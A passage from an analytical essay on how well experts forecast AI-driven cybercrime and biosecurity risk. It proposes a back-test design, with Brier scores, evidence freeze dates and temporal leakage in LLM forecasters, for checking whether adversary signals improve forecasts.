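In its 2026 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts to forecast the cybercrime losses that victims report to the FBI. These losses rose from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025. The median expert expected $25 billion in 2026 if AI progressed slowly through 2030 and $31 billion if it progressed rapidly. Growth at the average annual rate since 2022 would give about $27 billion, so the forecast for slow AI progress implies that growth will ease. The institute asked for forecasts under different rates of AI progress, but not under different adversary signals. The same survey format could test these signals, for example by asking what losses experts would expect if job advertisements for AI specialists tripled.

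Forecasters have often underestimated how quickly the technology itself would advance. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts gave a median estimate of 0.3% a year for the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. That estimate rose to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists at solving problems with experiments. Most participants expected that to happen after 2030, but a model had done it by April 2025, so the 0.3% estimate relies on a condition that no longer holds.

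Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found a similar error in a survey of 421 people. Their median forecast for the best score by the end of 2025 on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, was 62%, but the actual best score was 82%. They gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from medium to high, which it did. A question about persuasion had no result because OpenAI dropped the category, which is a good reason not to make a forecast depend on one company's labels.

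These errors don't show that the same people would underestimate criminals, who can be slow to use available capabilities. But a forecaster who expects a capability to arrive five years later than it does will probably also misjudge what adversaries mean when they say they are waiting for it.

### A back-test

A back-test could measure whether adversary signals improve forecasts. Researchers would freeze the evidence at 31 December 2025 and ask forecasters about events up to 30 November 2026. All the forecasters would get capability tests, base rates and the record of use, and a randomly chosen group would also get the adversary signals. The researchers would then compare the two groups' average Brier scores.

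*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026), which tests AI forecasters on past questions, explains two of the necessary choices. The first is to use the Brier score, which is strictly proper, meaning that forecasters get the best expected score only by reporting what they believe. The second is that the freeze must apply to the date of publication, not the date of the event. Hughes and colleagues' study covers forum threads up to 10 December 2025 but came out in 2026, so neither group could see its findings. The second group could see the original threads if the researchers had access to an archive saved at the time. Both groups could see the passages in Google's November 2025 reports that describe use, but only the second could see those that describe expectations.

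It isn't obvious which group would forecast better. At the end of 2025, most members of open forums still doubted that AI could do much for hacking, while Google described a maturing market for criminal AI tools. A forecaster who trusted the forums might therefore have been less accurate than one who hadn't read them.

In an invented back-test with 20 questions, 6 of the events happen. The group without signals gives each event a 30% chance and gets a Brier score of 0.21. The group with signals gives 50% to 8 events, of which 4 happen, and 15% to the other 12, of which 2 happen. Its score is 0.18. The improvement could easily be luck, because it is smaller than its standard error of about 0.035. Roughly 140 similar questions would be needed for the difference to reach twice its standard error. This estimate assumes the questions are independent, but the autumn rise could have turned dozens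 of answers to yes at once. The researchers should therefore include different kinds of actors and purposes, and repeat the test with other freeze dates.

They should also check calibration, meaning whether events given a 30% chance, for example, happen about 30% of the time. A group can have a good Brier score and still be poorly calibrated.

Knowledge of the outcome could easily spoil the comparison. Anyone who writes questions in December 2026 knows about the autumn rise and will be tempted to ask about it. A forecaster may then guess the answer just because the question was asked. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) found this problem in existing tests. It is safer to use questions written before the freeze, such as RAND's, which opened on 19 December 2025.

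Human forecasters can't forget 2026, so researchers might prefer to use AI models. But a model may have learned the outcomes in training unless its training data end before the freeze. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) proposes a way to estimate how much such knowledge improves a score and to adjust for it. Internet searches can also reveal outcomes, even when they are limited to older pages. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026), a model scored 0.108 with documents that revealed later events and 0.24 with documents that didn't, barely better than the 0.25 it would have got by answering 50% every time. The false improvement from the leaks is about five times as large as the gain from signals in the invented back-test.

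Researchers could avoid most of these problems by freezing the evidence now, collecting both sets of forecasts and waiting until November 2027. They would get no result for a year, but nobody taking part could know the answers.
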